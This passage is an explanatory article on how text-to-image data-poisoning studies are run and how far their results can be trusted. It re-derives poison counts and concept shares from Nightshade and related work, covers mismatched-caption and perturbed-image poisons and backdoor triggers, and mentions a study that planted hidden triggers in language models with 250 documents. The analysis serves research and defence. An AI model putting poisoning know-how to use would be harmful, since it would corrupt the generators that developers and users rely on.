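# Experimental validity of text-to-image poisoning studies

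## What does a text-to-image poisoning study measure?

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions of captioned images or more, many of them from the public web. Anyone can put a captioned image on the web, so in principle anyone can add material to the training data. Data poisoning means doing this deliberately to make the trained model malfunction. In a text-to-image poisoning study, researchers act as both attacker and developer. They add doctored image-caption pairs for a word such as "dog" to a training corpus, train a generator on the mixture, and count how often a request for a dog produces something else.

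The best-known result comes from *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), a University of Chicago paper published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. It reported that fewer than 100 poisoned image-text pairs were enough to completely control what Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), then the newest model in its family, drew for a chosen prompt. This was surprising because earlier poisoning attacks typically needed poisons approaching 20% of the training set. Shan and colleagues explain that although a generator may train on billions of pairs, an attacker has to outweigh only the thousands that concern the targeted word. Researchers still compare new attacks with Nightshade, which is one of the seven baselines in *Customization under Fire* (2026).

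Ben Zhao, one of the paper's authors, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that damaging larger models trained on billions of samples would take thousands of poisoned samples, as Smithsonian Magazine reported. "Fewer than 100" and "thousands" can both be right because they refer to different training set-ups.

### How a generator learns from captioned images

Most poisoning studies attack a version of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released generators. These are latent diffusion models, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

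Training puts every image-caption pair through the same steps. An image encoder compresses the picture into a small grid of numbers, the latent, which keeps what the picture shows and drops detail that people would hardly notice. (An encoder that shrinks each side eightfold turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64.) A text encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. The training program then mixes a random amount of noise into the latent and passes the noisy latent, together with the caption vectors, to the denoising network, whose whole task is to predict the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to make this quantity small:

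$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the latent at noise level $t$, $y$ the caption, $\tau$ the text encoder and $\epsilon_\theta$ the prediction of the network with weights $\theta$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs and noise levels. Captions help with the prediction because a very noisy latent could have come from almost any picture, and the word "dog" narrows the possibilities.

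The caption enters the denoising network through a mechanism called cross-attention. For each position in the latent the network computes a query vector, and for each caption word a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query with all the keys, and the better a word's key matches, the more of that word's value goes into the computation at that position:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

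$Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The network learns the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, which the network removes step by step, using the prompt in place of the caption. A decoder then turns the final latent into pixels.

In the 2021 paper, the text encoder was trained along with the denoising network. In Stable Diffusion, both encoders are pretrained and stay fixed, so the training data cannot affect them (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*). A poison can therefore act only on the denoising network, and mainly on the link it learns between words and latents. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists the denoising network at about 860 million weights and the text encoder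 at 123 million.

Developers can start this process in two ways. Training from scratch begins with random weights, so the network learns clean and poisoned pairs together. Continued training begins with a checkpoint (the saved weights of a trained model) and trains it on new data, called the update corpus. Poisoning papers also call this continuous training or fine-tuning. Both methods use the same loss, but a checkpoint can already draw dogs well when it receives the first poisoned pair. Continued training also takes far less compute, and most attacks use it. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), itself an attack paper, describes existing work as mainly limited to the fine-tuning stage.

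### What it means to poison a concept

In this literature, a concept is a word or phrase for an object or a style, such as "dog" or "cubism". Poisoning a concept means teaching the network to wrongly associate that word or phrase with a destination concept chosen by the attacker. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a prompt for "bird" produces an image of a chandelier.

A mismatched-caption (or dirty-label) poison is an ordinary image with a wrong caption, such as a photograph of a chandelier captioned "bird". In a perturbed-image (or clean-label) poison, the caption fits the image, but the attacker has subtly altered the pixels so that a person sees a bird while the image encoder produces a latent close to a chandelier's.

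The perturbed image works because the denoising network receives latents rather than pixels. A latent that resembles a chandelier's, paired with the caption "bird", is nearly the same training example whether it comes from a perturbed image or from an image that visibly doesn't match its caption. Perturbation helps the attacker avoid detection. *The Alignment Illusion* notes that a developer who checks whether captions fit their images has a good chance of catching visibly mismatched pairs.

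The loss is computed the same way for poisoned and clean pairs. Chandelier latents captioned "bird" and correctly captioned bird latents push the weights in different directions, and the outcome depends on how many of each there are, how strongly each one pushes, and the initial weights.

### One study from start to finish

The experimenter first chooses a concept to poison and a destination, which is what the model should depict instead. Shan and colleagues tested 121 concepts, both objects and art styles. The choice of concept can affect the result because a common word with thousands of clean images may resist an attack that succeeds against a rare one. The choice of destination also matters, since a successful attack is easier to recognize when the destination looks very different from the original concept.

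The experimenter next makes the poisons, choosing one of the two kinds and, for perturbed images, which encoder to target. An experimenter who targets the same encoder that the model under attack uses is assuming that a real attacker would know the developer's choice of encoder.

The experimenters then add the poisons to a corpus of clean pairs. The poison count is the number of poisoned pairs for one concept, and the concept share is that count divided by all the pairs for the concept in the same corpus. A hundred poisons would make up a quarter of all the dog pairs in an update corpus with 300 clean dog pairs, but only a third of one percent in a corpus with 30,000. Both studies could truthfully report "100 poisons". Even the overall size of the corpus can be unclear. For continued training, Shan and colleagues give 100,000 pairs in their main text and 50,000 in an appendix.

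A corpus can also be heavily poisoned even when there are few poisons per concept. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues used 40 poisons per concept, which they describe as a weak attack, but they poisoned up to 500 concepts at once while keeping the corpus at 50,000 pairs. At 500 concepts, there were 20,000 poisons, or 40% of the corpus.

When training the generator, the experimenter's main decision is whether to start from scratch or continue from a checkpoint. Shan and colleagues did both, though the SDXL figure comes from continued training. Smaller decisions include how long to train and how large a step to take after each batch. The experimenter also has to choose a model to compare with the poisoned one. The original checkpoint is the easy option, but a copy of it that has gone through the same continued training on clean pairs alone is better, because training on a small new corpus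 can change a model's pictures even without poison.

After training the model, the experimenter writes prompts and generates images. The prompts are usually short, such as "a photo of a dog", and Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each. Generating many images per prompt gives a precise rate for that prompt and that trained model, but it doesn't show what would happen with a longer prompt, or with a second model trained on the same mixture in a different random order.

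A person or a program must then judge the images. Shan and colleagues used both human participants and CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in the same space so that a program can compute how similar they are. A CLIP classifier assigns each image the most similar label from a fixed list. The attack success rate is the percentage of images judged not to show the concept requested in the prompt. This rate counts both an unrecognizable image and a clear picture of a cat as successes. Counting only pictures of the destination concept would be stricter and closer to the meaning of "control".

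Finally, the experimenter repeats the process with different numbers of poisons and plots the success rate against the poison count. A headline figure such as "fewer than 100" is the poison count at which the success rate passes a level the experimenter considers high enough. Choosing a different level gives a different figure from the same data.

### Three questions to ask of the number

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a vocabulary for these choices. They adapt it from the social sciences to a problem that poisoning research shares with most work on large models: the ideal experiment costs too much, so researchers run a cheaper one and rely on assumptions to cover the difference. The quantity of interest is a treatment effect,

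$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi]$$

where $\psi$ is the training recipe (data, architecture, random seeds and so on), $a$ is a change to that recipe, $y(a)$ is the outcome with the change and $y(\emptyset)$ the outcome without it. For poisoning, $a$ is the addition of a certain number of poisons and $y$ is the attack success rate.

Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the poison caused the effect. It depends on the choice of comparison model, the second term of the formula. If the clean model already fails on 10 images in 100 and the poisoned one on 80, the poison accounts for only 70 points. Ding and colleagues demonstrate one way to check for cause on a small scale. They continued training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on three corpora: one clean, one with poisons that turned "fish" into a bicycle, and one with poisons that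 turned "bird" into a chandelier. The two poisoned corpora each had 200 poisons among 20,000 pairs. They then gave all three models the prompt "a photo of bird" with the same random seed, and mapped which parts of each picture the network had tied to the word "bird". The map outlined a bird for the clean model and for the one with the fish poisons, and a chandelier for the third. So neither the extra training nor the mere presence of poison explains the chandelier. A single prompt and seed can't show how often this happens, but the comparison is strong evidence of cause. Poisoning studies generally have strong internal validity, because the experimenters decide which model gets the poison.

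Construct validity is the extent to which a study measures what it claims to measure. It depends partly on how the generated images are judged. If a CLIP classifier labels a slightly odd dog as a wolf, the attack success rate goes up although most people would still see a dog. Construct validity also depends on the treatment. König and colleagues call continued training a "proxy treatment" when it stands in for training from scratch, and they class this as a threat to construct validity because the experiment may be measuring a different effect from the one in the claim. In their example from privacy research, fine-tuning a model repeatedly on the same examples tends to overstate how much private data would leak after ordinary pretraining, in which the model passes over the data once and soon forgets much of what came early.

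Whether continued training is a proxy depends on the claim. If the claim is that a company could pick up poisoned images when it updates an existing generator with newly scraped data, continued training tests that directly. It is a proxy only when someone uses the result to describe a model trained from scratch on all its data together.

External validity is the extent to which a result holds in other settings, such as another corpus, a larger model, a rarer concept or a longer prompt. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score at best measures performance relative to one dataset and one learning problem, and that any broader conclusion needs further assumptions. Likewise, an attack success rate measured on 121 concepts with a short prompt applies only to those concepts and that prompt until someone gives a reason to extend it. Extending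 a result to a larger corpus is harder. A result from 100,000 pairs may not hold for billions, and König and colleagues point out that small experiments alone cannot settle whether an effect survives a change of scale, so larger ones are needed. They also warn that threats to validity accumulate when a study combines several shortcuts, as a poisoning study does when it continues training from a checkpoint, trains on a small corpus and uses CLIP to judge the images.

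## Which models and training corpora have the studies used?

The usual poisoning experiment starts from a released checkpoint, most often a version of Stable Diffusion, and continues training it on a corpus thousands of times smaller than the original training corpus. The evidence that this design is usual comes from the remark in *The Alignment Illusion* and from Shan and colleagues, who wrote that no earlier poisoning attack on diffusion models had attempted training from scratch, which they called prohibitively expensive. Both are passing remarks rather than surveys, and both come from people presenting new attacks, who have some reason to stress what earlier ones left out.

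### When a small corpus is the real setting

Some attacks target models that people train on a few images in practice. *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025), a doctoral thesis by Nightshade's lead author, describes a mimic who fine-tunes a general-purpose generator on one artist's work to imitate the artist's style. Glaze, a tool from the same laboratory, slightly alters the artist's pictures before they go online, so that the mimic's model learns a different style. Ding and colleagues group Glaze with Mist, a similar tool, and note that the training data in this setting may be a few images of one style.

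An experiment on Glaze can therefore use a tiny corpus without simplifying the real situation. The artist may also control most of the relevant data, which an attacker targeting the word "dog" never does. Still, the thesis includes tests where artists can protect only some of the work the mimic collects.

A backdoor attack makes a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Ding and colleagues list BadT2I, a 2023 attack by Zhai and colleagues, among those that assume the attacker can change the diffusion process or the training loss. Someone who only posts pictures on the web can do neither, so on that description the number of poison samples used in BadT2I isn't comparable with the number used in Nightshade. Ding and colleagues contrast BadT2I with SilentBadDiffusion, a 2024 attack by Wang and colleagues that uses long descriptive prompts as triggers to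 make a model reproduce copyrighted images and does not change the training process. The paper's subtitle describes causing copyright breaches "without adjusting finetuning pipeline", so the attack targets fine-tuning.

Nightshade and the work of Ding and colleagues make broader claims than Glaze, about general-purpose generators. Both use small corpora to support conclusions about models trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs. The table compares their experiments with those in Glaze.

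| Experiment | Starting point | Stage | Corpus | Poisons | How judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Random weights | From scratch | 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions | Up to 1,000 for one concept | CLIP classifier, human raters |
| Shan and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, DeepFloyd | Continued training | 100,000 or 50,000 pairs from LAION-5B | Up to 1,000 for one concept | CLIP classifier, human raters |
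| Ding and colleagues, one concept | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Continued training | 20,000 pairs | 200 for one concept | Attention maps |
| Ding and colleagues, many concepts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL | Continued training | 50,000 pairs from LAION-Aesthetics | 40 for each of 100 to 500 concepts | CLIP score, aesthetics score |
| Ding and colleagues, many concepts | Random weights | From scratch | 150,000 pairs from LAION-Aesthetics | 40 or 120 for each of 100 to 500 concepts | CLIP score, aesthetics score |
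| Ding and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Random weights | From scratch | 50,000 small images in 10 classes, plus poisons | 3,000 for each of 2 to 10 classes | Image classifier |
| Ding and colleagues, ImageNet | Their own model, trained on 1.2 million images | Continued training | 5,000 pairs in 100 classes | 50 for each of 10 to 100 classes | Image classifier |
| Glaze, as described by Shan | Stable Diffusion | Fine-tuning to one style | One artist's work | All or part of that work | Artists' ratings, CLIP-based genre shift |

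### The models trained from scratch

Shan and colleagues trained the largest of the from-scratch models. They drew 1 million pairs at random from Conceptual Captions, a public collection of about 3.3 million, and followed the training configuration of Rombach and colleagues. To check that the smaller corpus hadn't made the model much worse, they measured its Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. The clean model scored 17.5, against 16.8 for one trained on the full collection. Each concept they later poisoned had, on average, about 2,260 related pairs among the million.

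This is a fair test of training on clean and poisoned pairs together, but a small one. Shan and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 2 was pretrained on roughly 600 million pairs, 600 times as many.

Ding and colleagues trained their own from-scratch models on only 150,000 pairs, and the smaller corpus produced weaker generators. Without any poison, 76% of the from-scratch model's images passed their CLIP-score test for matching the prompt, compared with 90% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 after continued training on clean data. This difference in quality confounds any comparison between their two kinds of model.

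The number of poisons used for these models is unclear. The text gives 40 per concept, as in the continued-training runs, but the set-up also gives a rule of 0.0008 times the corpus size, which yields 40 for 50,000 pairs and 120 for 150,000. With 500 poisoned concepts, poisons would make up 13% of the 150,000-pair corpus at 40 per concept and 40% at 120 per concept.

The paper's other numbers favor 120. Ding and colleagues compute a quantity called feature AD, which is the average distance between image and caption over the whole corpus:

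$$\text{feature AD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs and $D$ is the distance between image $x_i$ and caption $y_i$ in CLIP's space. Because this is an average, it should rise in proportion to the fraction of mismatched pairs. Poisoning 500 concepts raises it from 0.514 to 0.703 in the 50,000-pair corpus and from 0.513 to 0.703 in the 150,000-pair corpus. With only 40 poisons per concept, the average for the larger corpus should have risen about a third as much, to roughly 0.58. Ding and colleagues also attribute the near-identical values to "the same poison ratio". The from-scratch models therefore almost certainly received three times as many poisons per concept as the text says, so the two sets of results can't be treated as a comparison at equal poison counts.

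The CIFAR-10 models were also trained from scratch, but they are much simpler. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and Ding and colleagues used the class names as captions. For each poisoned class, they used 5,000 correct pairs and 3,000 wrong ones, a concept share of 37.5%. They use this experiment only to support the LAION results, which seems right, since a model with a ten-word vocabulary has few concepts to confuse.

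### The checkpoints and their update corpora

Shan and colleagues report that SDXL has 2.6 billion parameters and Stable Diffusion 2 has 865 million. They added DeepFloyd because its architecture differs from both. Each checkpoint was trained on at least about 600 million pairs, roughly 6,000 times as many as an update corpus of 100,000.

The two Chicago papers chose their clean pairs differently. Shan and colleagues sampled from LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned web images, although Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset selected for visual quality. Their update therefore changes the kind of image the model is trained on, even without poison. Ding and colleagues sampled from LAION-Aesthetics itself, so their clean pairs more closely resemble the checkpoint's original training data. LAION-Aesthetics has 120 million pairs and covers more than 10,000 object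 nouns.

The two studies also mixed in the poison differently. Shan and colleagues describe a fixed number of clean pairs "along with" the poisons, while Ding and colleagues kept the total fixed and replaced clean pairs with poisons. When Ding and colleagues poisoned 500 concepts in a corpus of 50,000 pairs, only 30,000 clean pairs remained. Some of the damage to such a model could in principle come from having less clean data, although the poison is a far more likely cause. Training on 30,000 clean pairs alone would separate the two effects.

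The ImageNet experiment is the only one in the table whose experimenters built the checkpoint themselves. ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. Ding and colleagues trained a clean generator on all 1.2 million training images, with captions written by a captioning model, and then continued training it on 5,000 pairs from 100 classes. An advantage of this approach is that they could count the clean images of a concept, such as dogs, in the training data. Outside researchers can't do this for SDXL because its pretraining data is internal to its developer.

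The update corpus in that experiment is extreme, though. Each clean class contributed 50 correct pairs, and each poisoned class contributed 50 wrong pairs and no correct ones, so the concept share was 100%. Only the checkpoint's earlier training could counteract the poison. Unsurprisingly, with ten classes poisoned, the classifier recognized the requested class in only 1.3% of the images for those classes. A developer who scraped new pictures from the web would normally collect some correct ones too.

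### 100,000 pairs or 50,000?

Shan and colleagues' paper gives two conflicting corpus sizes for the experiments behind Nightshade's best-known figure. The larger size appears twice in the main text and again in the table of training configurations, while the appendix gives the smaller one in its separate descriptions of Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd. The paper's third version still contains both.

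Four of the five researchers on Ding and colleagues' paper also worked on Nightshade, so their account of it is useful evidence. In their analysis of poisoning many concepts at once, they say that the earlier work used 40 poisons per concept and a corpus of 50,000. That supports the appendix, at least for the experiments with many concepts. But they also say that the earlier work kept the poisons for a single concept at or below 1% of the corpus. The basic mismatched-caption attack in Nightshade used up to 1,000 poisons, which is 1% of 100,000 and 2% of 50,000. This supports the main text, unless they were leaving that attack out. Nightshade may have used both corpus sizes in different experiments.

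A factor of two sounds minor beside 600 million pairs, but it matters for the concept share. Shan and colleagues estimate that the checkpoints had learned each targeted concept from an average of 986,000 clean pairs. Out of about 600 million, that is roughly one pair in 600. If LAION-5B has a similar mix, a random sample of 100,000 contains about 164 clean pairs for a typical concept, and a sample of 50,000 contains about 82. A hundred poisons would then make up 38% of the concept's pairs in the larger corpus and 55% in the smaller one. So it isn't clear whether the hundred poisons in the headline were outnumbered by clean pairs for the same concept or outnumbered them. (These are averages, and a common word such as "dog" would have more clean pairs than a rare art style.)

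It is safest to cite the result with both the range, 50,000 to 100,000, and the poison count. Replications should publish the number of clean pairs for each concept, which would make the total much less important.

### Why experimenters start from a checkpoint

Computing time explains most of the studies' choices of model. Each model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch took eight days, or 192 GPU-hours, on one Nvidia A100, a data-center processor. They give a figure of about 150,000 GPU-hours for the first version of Stable Diffusion, which is nearly 800 times as much and equals 17 years on a single processor.

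A poisoning study also needs many training runs. Testing 121 concepts one at a time, at a single poison count, would take 968 days of processor time even with the small model. At the scale of the first Stable Diffusion, it would take about 18 million GPU-hours and still give only one data point per concept. Starting from a checkpoint makes it feasible to vary the concept, the poison count and the base model.

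### Do developers train this way themselves?

Shan and colleagues also argue that continued training is realistic, because developers face the same costs and commonly update existing models on newly collected data instead of starting again. Their examples include Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, which each continued from an earlier version, and SDXL 1.0, which continued from SDXL 0.9. They name NovelAI, Scenario.gg and Lensa AI as companies that trained public models further on data suited to their own products, and say that online platforms sell continued training as a service.

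Companies like these actually use continued training, so it is not a proxy in their case, and new poison competes directly only with the clean pairs in the update. If a company collects from a few art sites, a group of artists posting there could plausibly supply a large share of the pairs for one style. A small update corpus is a reasonable model of this threat.

The examples show that companies continue training, but not that they do it on 50,000 or 100,000 random pairs from LAION-5B. A company that wants a better portrait app will choose portraits, and its corpus might have thousands of clean pairs for "face" and almost none for "boat". The same number of poisoned pairs would then make up a much larger share of the pairs for "boat" than for "face". On a platform that sells training as a service, the customer may supply the pictures, so an attacker would have to get poisoned pictures into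 that customer's collection, not just onto the public web.

Some new models cannot continue training from the previous model's weights. SDXL has about three times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion 2 and a different architecture, so its developer could not simply have loaded the old weights and resumed training. The examples from Stable Diffusion are steps within a model family. A new family needs its own large training run at some point, and the from-scratch experiments imitate poisoning during that run.

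The examples also date from 2022 and 2023, when Stable Diffusion checkpoints were the obvious base for a small company's product. They are good evidence about that market but much weaker evidence about the leading generators of 2026, whose developers may update old weights, train from scratch, or do both at different stages.

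## Does continuing from a trained checkpoint overstate how few poison images are needed?

The answer depends on which training run the attacker wants to poison. When a developer updates an existing checkpoint with a modest batch of new pairs, a hundred poisons is a reasonable estimate of how many the attack needs. If a model instead learns a concept from a million clean images and the poisons together, that estimate is probably too low by a factor of a few hundred. Most of the evidence comes from Shan and colleagues, who ran the same attack in both settings.

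### Poison counts in the two settings

Shan and colleagues first tested mismatched-caption poisons. In the model they trained from scratch, 500 poisons for a concept gave a success rate of 77% according to the CLIP classifier and 82% according to human raters. With 1,000 poisons, the rates rose to 92% and 98%. The pretrained checkpoints needed slightly more poisons, with 750 giving about 85% and 1,000 giving more than 90%.

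Perturbed-image poisons worked at much lower counts. In both settings, 50 gave a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. The headline figure of "fewer than 100" falls between these counts, so "completely control" somewhat overstates the result, since perhaps one picture in five would still show what the prompt requested.

Going by the number of poison images alone, a checkpoint is no easier to poison than a model trained from scratch, but surprisingly, it isn't much harder either. The pretrained models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related images, and the from-scratch model from about 2,260, a 436-fold difference. If clean images always diluted poison in the same way, the pretrained models should have needed far more poison images, but the number needed hardly differed.

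### The share of poison in a small update

The 986,000 images are no longer in the training data when the poisons are added, so the poisons compete directly only with the 82 to 164 clean pairs that a random update would contain for an average concept. A hundred poisons therefore make up 38% or 55% of the concept's pairs, depending on the size of the update, whereas they would make up about 4% in the from-scratch corpus.

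Doing the same calculation for each reported result gives the following shares.

| Training | Poison | Count | Success rate | Clean pairs for the concept | Concept share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Mismatched caption | 500 | 77% (CLIP), 82% (people) | 2,260 | 18% |
| From scratch | Mismatched caption | 1,000 | 92% (CLIP), 98% (people) | 2,260 | 31% |
| Continued | Mismatched caption | 750 | 85% | 82–164 | 82–90% |
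| Continued | Mismatched caption | 1,000 | Over 90% | 82–164 | 86–92% |
| From scratch | Perturbed image | 50 | 70–80% | 2,260 | 2% |
| From scratch | Perturbed image | 200 | Over 84% | 2,260 | 8% |
| Continued | Perturbed image | 50 | 70–80% | 82–164 | 23–38% |
| Continued | Perturbed image | 200 | Over 84% | 82–164 | 55–71% |

Poisoning a trained checkpoint required a much larger share of the concept's training pairs than poisoning a model trained from scratch. More than four fifths of the pairs needed mismatched captions for the attack to succeed 85% of the time on checkpoints, while less than a fifth was enough for a similar result from scratch. The earlier training therefore does protect the concept, but the number of poison images needed stays low because a small random update contains very few pictures of any one thing.

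The checkpoint's protection against poisoning can be estimated by assuming that a perturbed image is equally strong in both settings. Equal numbers of perturbed images had about equal success, so the clean data must have offered about equal resistance. One setting had 2,260 clean pairs, and the other had about 82 to 164 new ones plus whatever the checkpoint retained. On that assumption, the checkpoint's 986,000 old images offered about as much resistance as 2,100 new ones. This figure is rough, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training data. But it shows why a poison count from continued training can't simply carry over to training from scratch, where all 986,000 images would be in the corpus alongside the poisons.

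### Scaling up the from-scratch result

Shan and colleagues also measured how clean data affects the attack when a model is trained from scratch. As they added clean LAION-5B pairs for a concept to the corpus, the number of poisons needed for a 90% success rate rose linearly. They report that, on average, the attack succeeds when the poisons equal 2% of the clean pairs related to the concept.

Applied to the average concept in Stable Diffusion 2's pretraining data, this rule gives

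$$0.02 \times 986{,}000 \approx 19{,}700$$

poisons, about 200 times the headline figure. Ben Zhao's remark that larger models would take thousands of samples points the same way, though this estimate is higher. An attack of this size isn't out of the question. It would still be only one pair in 30,000 in a corpus of 600 million, and a large group of artists could produce it.

However, the extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight from a few thousand clean pairs to nearly a million. It also assumes that a bigger model needs the same proportion of poison, although a bigger model might learn a rare association from fewer examples. Two further assumptions are that the poisons are spread through the training run as they were in the small experiment, and that the developer's filters remove poisoned and clean pairs at the same rate. The figure of 986,000 is also an average, so a common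 word would need more poison and a rare art style less.

The rule also fits poorly with the success rates in the same paper. Two percent of the 2,260 clean pairs is 45, so about 45 poisons should have been enough for 90% success in the from-scratch model. But 50 poisons gave only 70–80%, and for 200 poisons Shan and colleagues state only that the rate exceeded 84%. Two hundred is 8.8% of the clean pairs, and 8.8% of 986,000 is about 87,000.

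Both sets of results could be right if the straight line doesn't pass through zero. The number of poisons $n$ would then depend on the number of clean pairs $c$ as

$$n = a + 0.02c$$

where $a$ is a minimum that the attack needs however little clean data there is. With $a$ at about 155, the formula gives 200 poisons for the small model and 19,900 for the large corpus, so the original extrapolation would barely change. If the requirement is instead strictly proportional and the true rate is nearer 9%, the answer is more than four times higher. Either way the estimate is in the tens of thousands, and a from-scratch experiment with 20,000 or 50,000 clean pairs for one concept would narrow it.

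### Why do so many clean images protect so little?

One explanation is that the update overwrites what the checkpoint had learned. Neural networks tend to lose old associations when they train on new data that contradicts them, and only the few clean pairs in the update reinforce what the network learned from the 986,000 earlier pictures. If so, the mixture of data in the update matters much more than the checkpoint's history.

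If overwriting happens, it is mostly confined to the poisoned word. Ding and colleagues continued training Stable Diffusion 1.5 in five separate runs, each with a different concept poisoned and with poisons making up 1% of the corpus. By a CLIP-score test, only 11.6% of the images for the poisoned concepts still matched their prompts, compared with 83.2% for 500 unpoisoned concepts. After clean training, they measured 90% for the unpoisoned concepts. The network had learned new meanings for the poisoned words but could still draw well, with 92% of the images for those words passing an aesthetics test.

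A small update can also hide knowledge without removing it. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods that developers use to make a generator stop drawing a concept, such as a celebrity's face or a copyrighted character. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then continued training it on similar concepts. After they erased 100 celebrities with a method called ESD, a face classifier recognized the right person in 14% of the pictures. After they fine-tuned the model on other celebrities, the figure for the erased ones rose to 95%. For three erased objects (automobiles, ships and birds), it rose from 19% to 99%. The fine-tuning data did not include the erased concepts, so the model had evidently kept most of what it needed to draw them.

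The results varied greatly by method. With UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights directly instead of training them step by step, recognition of the erased celebrities rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) uses the term "erasure persistence" for whether a concept stays erased after later fine-tuning, and notes that it has received little attention in most work on erasure. Poisoning differs from erasure in that it links the word to a new picture. Still, given these experiments, we can't safely assume that a checkpoint has forgotten dogs just because it draws cats when asked for a dog.

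Another explanation is that the absolute number of examples matters more than their share of the training data. Some evidence from web-scale image generators supports this. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images a generator needs before it can imitate a person's face or an art style. They took lists of 400 people or artists, counted each one's images in the training data of three Stable Diffusion models, generated 1,000 images for each, and looked for the count at which imitation improved sharply. That count was between 200 and 600 images, in datasets of billions.

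In this observational study, Verma and colleagues compare people with different image counts, and must assume that nothing else about those people explains the difference. They estimate that the direct experiment, adding images of a single concept and retraining, would cost about $10 million for a concept with 100,000 images. Still, the result makes it plausible that a few hundred consistent pairs can teach a large model an association even from scratch.

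Training a model on pictures of a little-known painter doesn't test whether poison images can displace an established meaning, because the painter's name, unlike "dog", has no strong visual meaning beforehand. The same caveat applies to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). In that study, 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes, but clean text gives the trigger phrase no rival meaning.

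Experiments on CLIP itself are closer to image generation. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), attacks on a single target image reached maximum success at 35 poisons per target. When the dataset was enlarged with the poisoned fraction held constant, success rose quickly and then leveled off. The fraction can't explain that rise because it never changed, so the number of poisons must matter. But the experiment added poisons and clean data together. Showing that the fraction doesn't matter would require holding the number of poisons constant while adding clean data for the same concept. Shan and colleagues did roughly this in their from-scratch experiment, and the number of poisons needed went up. That is the most direct evidence available for a concept that also has clean training data, and it counts against the idea that a fixed number is enough.

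The remaining explanation is that each poison has much more effect than a clean pair. This is certainly at least partly true, because switching from mismatched captions to perturbed images cut the number needed several times over with the same model and clean data. A diffusion model that fitted its corpus perfectly would reproduce the mixture, so if one "bird" caption in fifty came with a chandelier, about one "bird" picture in fifty would be a chandelier. But in the from-scratch model, a poison share of about 2% produced a failure rate of 70–80%, which also suggests that each poison has a disproportionate effect.

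In continued training, pairs with mismatched captions made up 82–90% of the concept's pairs in the update, and the attack succeeded 85% of the time, roughly what a simple mixture would give. The match may be a coincidence, but the low poison counts in training from scratch are still more surprising than the better-known ones in continued training.

Part of the extra potency may come from consistency. Verma and colleagues found that only 60% of the images whose captions mention a person or style contain it, so web data already has many accidental mismatches. Generators learn the right association anyway, presumably because the mismatched images differ from one another while the correct ones are alike. Poison images for one concept, however, all show the same wrong thing. Many of the 2,260 clean pairs may also have been only loosely about the concept, which would make them counteract the poison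 less than the same number of closely matched pairs. Image generators also usually strengthen the prompt's influence during generation, a setting called guidance, which could turn a modest association into a dominant one.

### Does the poison survive further training?

Shan and colleagues tested whether later clean data would undo the attack. They took a model poisoned with 500 samples, continued training it on 200,000 clean pairs, and still measured a success rate of 84%.

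This is evidence against the simplest version of overwriting, in which the most recent training data always determines what the model learns. The clean run came after the update that planted the poison and was two to four times as large. If recency alone explained why 986,000 old images offered so little protection, the clean run should have overwritten the poison too. A combination of overwriting and potent poisons fits the evidence better.

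The 200,000 pairs were less of a challenge than they sound, though, because at one pair in about 600, they would have included about 330 clean pictures of an average concept, fewer than the 500 poisons. The test shows that an attack can survive a moderate amount of ordinary training, but not what would happen after millions of new pairs, or after a developer noticed the fault and collected several thousand correct pictures of the concept.

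Ding and colleagues found a similar persistence in a model with 500 poisoned concepts. After the attack, which used perturbed images, 56.6% of the model's pictures matched their prompts. Further training on 5,000 clean pairs raised the figure to 66.0%, and 10,000 pairs raised it to 70.2%. Training on 30,000 pairs raised it to only 73.3%, about halfway back to the clean model's 90%. They conclude that returning to a checkpoint saved before the attack is more efficient.

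Poisoned concepts largely stayed wrong after further training, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues found that erased concepts often came back when the model trained on other things. One possible reason is that most erasure methods only train the model to ignore a word, while poisoning trains it to draw something specific, which later training has to replace. The experiments also used different fine-tuning data and step sizes, which may explain the difference instead.

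### Experiments that would separate the explanations

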